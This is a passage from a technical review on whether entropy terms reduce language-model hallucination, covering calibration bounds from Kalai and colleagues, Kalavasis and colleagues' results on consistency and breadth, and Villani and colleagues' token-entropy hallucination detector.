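Two studies described earlier tested entropy terms more directly. Jin, Wang and colleagues trained models on general instructions with a plain entropy bonus, which did not clearly improve accuracy on exam questions and greatly reduced it in one model. Krishnan and colleagues' correctness-dependent loss raised accuracy on TriviaQA, but that result provides little evidence about the effect of adding a uniform bonus.

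### Why a calibrated model makes errors on rare facts

Theory gives a reason to doubt that better calibration alone would make a model more truthful. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch on a given day, which no rule can predict from other facts. Their argument has three steps:

1. The share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates how often the next fact will be new. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear once, about 20% of further facts from the same source will be ones the sample lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
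2. A calibrated model must match that figure, so about 20% of the facts it generates must be absent from its training data.
3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false.

In their simplest theorem, the following bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

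where n is the number of training documents. The bound assumes error-free training text, at most one fact per document and no prompts. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have equal expected probability. Without the assumption about probabilities, the third term grows in proportion to n, and the bound may exclude nothing for a large collection of text.

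Even the simple version is uninformative about birthdays. Each true date has 364 false alternatives, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version with prompts that handles this case:

error rate ≥ share of prompts seen once − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any prompt) − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, δ measures miscalibration, and the share counts only prompts whose single training example gives an answer. With N = 100 million and 20% of the examples seen once, the lower limit on the error rate is 18% for a model with δ = 0. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20%, so the limit is close to the best achievable rate.

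The proof turns generation into classification. Suppose a classifier has to separate true statements from random false ones in an equal mix. It can do this by accepting every statement to which a language model gives a probability above a threshold. The language model's error rate is then at least twice the classifier's, minus δ and a term that is small when there are many wrong answers. No classifier can do well on birthdays missing from the training data, so the language model can't either.

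The quantity δ, which connects this result to entropy terms, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them. If the model's probabilities for those statements are multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, δ equals the size of the slope of the likelihood loss at s = 1. Minimising the likelihood loss therefore brings δ to zero if the model is flexible enough. With an entropy bonus, the slope of the whole loss must be zero instead, which gives δ = β × |slope of entropy|. This extension is derived for a bonus on whole responses, and no experiment has tested it.

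A larger δ lowers the theoretical minimum error rate, but the actual error rate need not fall, because δ is an absolute value and counts too little probability on known facts as well as too much. Suppose a program asks for the birthdays of 100 people. The model has learned 80 of them and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the rest. Treating a date as one choice among 365, an entropy bonus with β = 0.2 lowers the probability of each known date from 1 to 0.73:

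| How the program answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, no bonus | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Samples, with bonus | 58 | 42 | 0 |
| Takes the most likely date, with or without bonus | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Withholds dates with a probability below 0.5, with or without bonus | 80 | 0 | 20 |

An entropy penalty would not prevent errors on facts the model doesn't know, such as an unknown birthday, because a confident guess is as likely to be wrong as a hesitant one. The model can avoid these errors only by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates, though it is a poor model of language.

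"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination after post-training partly to how tests are scored. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering raises the expected score only above that confidence. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so an answer that is right 95% of the time earns 0.5 on average and one that is right 80% of the time loses 1. Under this scoring, calibration affects the number of false answers, because an overconfident model answers too often. A model that an entropy bonus has made underconfident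 withholds answers it should give.

These theorems have several limitations when applied to real models. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper on the same framework, points out that the framework counts anything the source of the training text could produce as a "fact", so a true statement that could never appear in Wikipedia is a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The theorems also give no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala expect the titles of published articles to be such facts, and suggest that invented references have other causes, such as limited model capacity.

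Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information, because a single fact can be worded in many ways. They consider calibrated token probabilities "not particularly meaningful" for this purpose, noting that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly produced gibberish. The entropy terms discussed here act on tokens, so even if they made token calibration perfect, that would not settle how the theorem applies. Calibration over facts may also be impractical to measure in ordinary text. The GPT-4 plots that both papers reprint as supporting evidence show calibration on multiple-choice questions instead.

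### Avoiding falsehoods and keeping breadth

A model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study whether a model can avoid them and still produce every valid output. A learner sees random examples from an infinite set of valid strings. It isn't told which set this is, but it knows a list of candidate sets that includes it. The learner is *consistent* if, as the examples accumulate, the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen approaches zero. It has *breadth* if the probability that it can output every valid string it has not seen approaches one.

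Suppose the valid set is either all whole numbers or all whole numbers except one. A learner that names only numbers larger than any it has seen will eventually name only valid numbers, because it will pass the excluded number if there is one. But it leaves out smaller valid numbers it has not seen. A learner with breadth must include those, and if 17 has not appeared, no finite number of examples can show whether 17 is excluded or merely rare.

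Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most collections of candidate sets, no learner from a large class that includes next-token predictors can be both consistent and broad. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that consistency alone is possible for any countable list of candidates.

The strict definitions make the result less informative about practice. A learner fails if it can output even one invalid string, however improbable. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so an ordinary language model sampled without truncation always fails. The Kalai bounds give an error rate, but the theorem does not specify how often a model with a given breadth must be wrong.

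Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable list of candidates if it also sees examples labelled as invalid. In the example, a label on 17 would be enough to settle the question. An entropy or variance term can make the model's output broader or narrower, but it doesn't supply such labels or any other information about which statements are false.

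### Token entropy as an error detector

Entropy can still help to find errors after a model has made them. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models and eight question-answering datasets. For each of the 80 combinations, they collected 500 answers, recorded the entropy at every token and had GPT-4.1-nano label the answers as hallucinated or not.

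The distribution of token entropies differed significantly between hallucinated and sound answers in 72 of the 80 combinations, but the median difference between the means was only 0.19 standard deviations. If both distributions were bell-shaped, a random token from a hallucinated answer would have higher entropy than one from a sound answer only about 55% of the time. After Villani and colleagues removed the difference in means, the distributions still differed in all 80 combinations. The spread or the extremes of entropy therefore also carry information, which is the closest this study comes to evidence about variance. Pooling thousands of tokens makes even slight differences statistically significant, so these counts do not show how useful the signal is.

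The detector combines the average and maximum token entropy in an answer. For each value, it finds the share of reference tokens with entropy no higher than that value, then takes the geometric mean of the two shares. If the shares are 70% for the average and 95% for the maximum, the score is √(0.70 × 0.95) = 0.82. The maximum matters because an answer may contain one uncertain date among many predictable words.

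For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC of this score ranged from 0.57 on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, to 0.79 on arithmetic problems. The AUROC of average entropy alone was within about 0.02 of the combined score's on every dataset. Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to test the detector, so performance on new answers could be lower. They note that the method weakens for answers shorter than ten tokens and fails when a model is confidently wrong, for example because it learned a falsehood from its training data.

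Token entropy also reflects differences in wording. A model that always names Canberra as Australia's capital might begin its answer with "Canberra", "It" or "The" with equal probability. Its first-token entropy would then be 1.10 nats, higher than the 0.69 nats of a model that is equally likely to answer "Canberra" or "Sydney". Semantic entropy avoids this problem but requires several samples. In Villani and colleagues' tests, their single-pass score still beat semantic entropy in 72% of comparisons, perhaps because short answers vary less in wording.

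### Why a useful detector may be a poor training target

None of this shows that regularising entropy during training would reduce errors. Suppose each of a model's 70 right answers has an average entropy of 0.3 nats and each of its 30 wrong answers has 0.6. A detector can then separate them perfectly. An entropy penalty strong enough to bring every answer's entropy close to zero would remove the difference, and all 30 errors could remain. An entropy bonus could do the same by raising both groups to similar levels. Entropy is useful for detection because it differs between right and wrong answers, but a uniform penalty or bonus applies to every answer regardless of whether it is correct.

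Two of the reinforcement-learning results described earlier support this concern. Some runs that rewarded self-certainty produced models that were certain and wrong. In Jin, Gao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding low entropy made the probabilities of right and wrong responses harder to tell apart. Both studies used mathematics problems, and neither isolated the effect on factual recall.

A signal can remain informative even when a model is trained on it. Krishnan and colleagues trained directly on entropy, using the correct tokens to determine whether to raise or lower it, and semantic entropy became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the improvement was very small on TriviaQA, where the model had to recall the facts itself.
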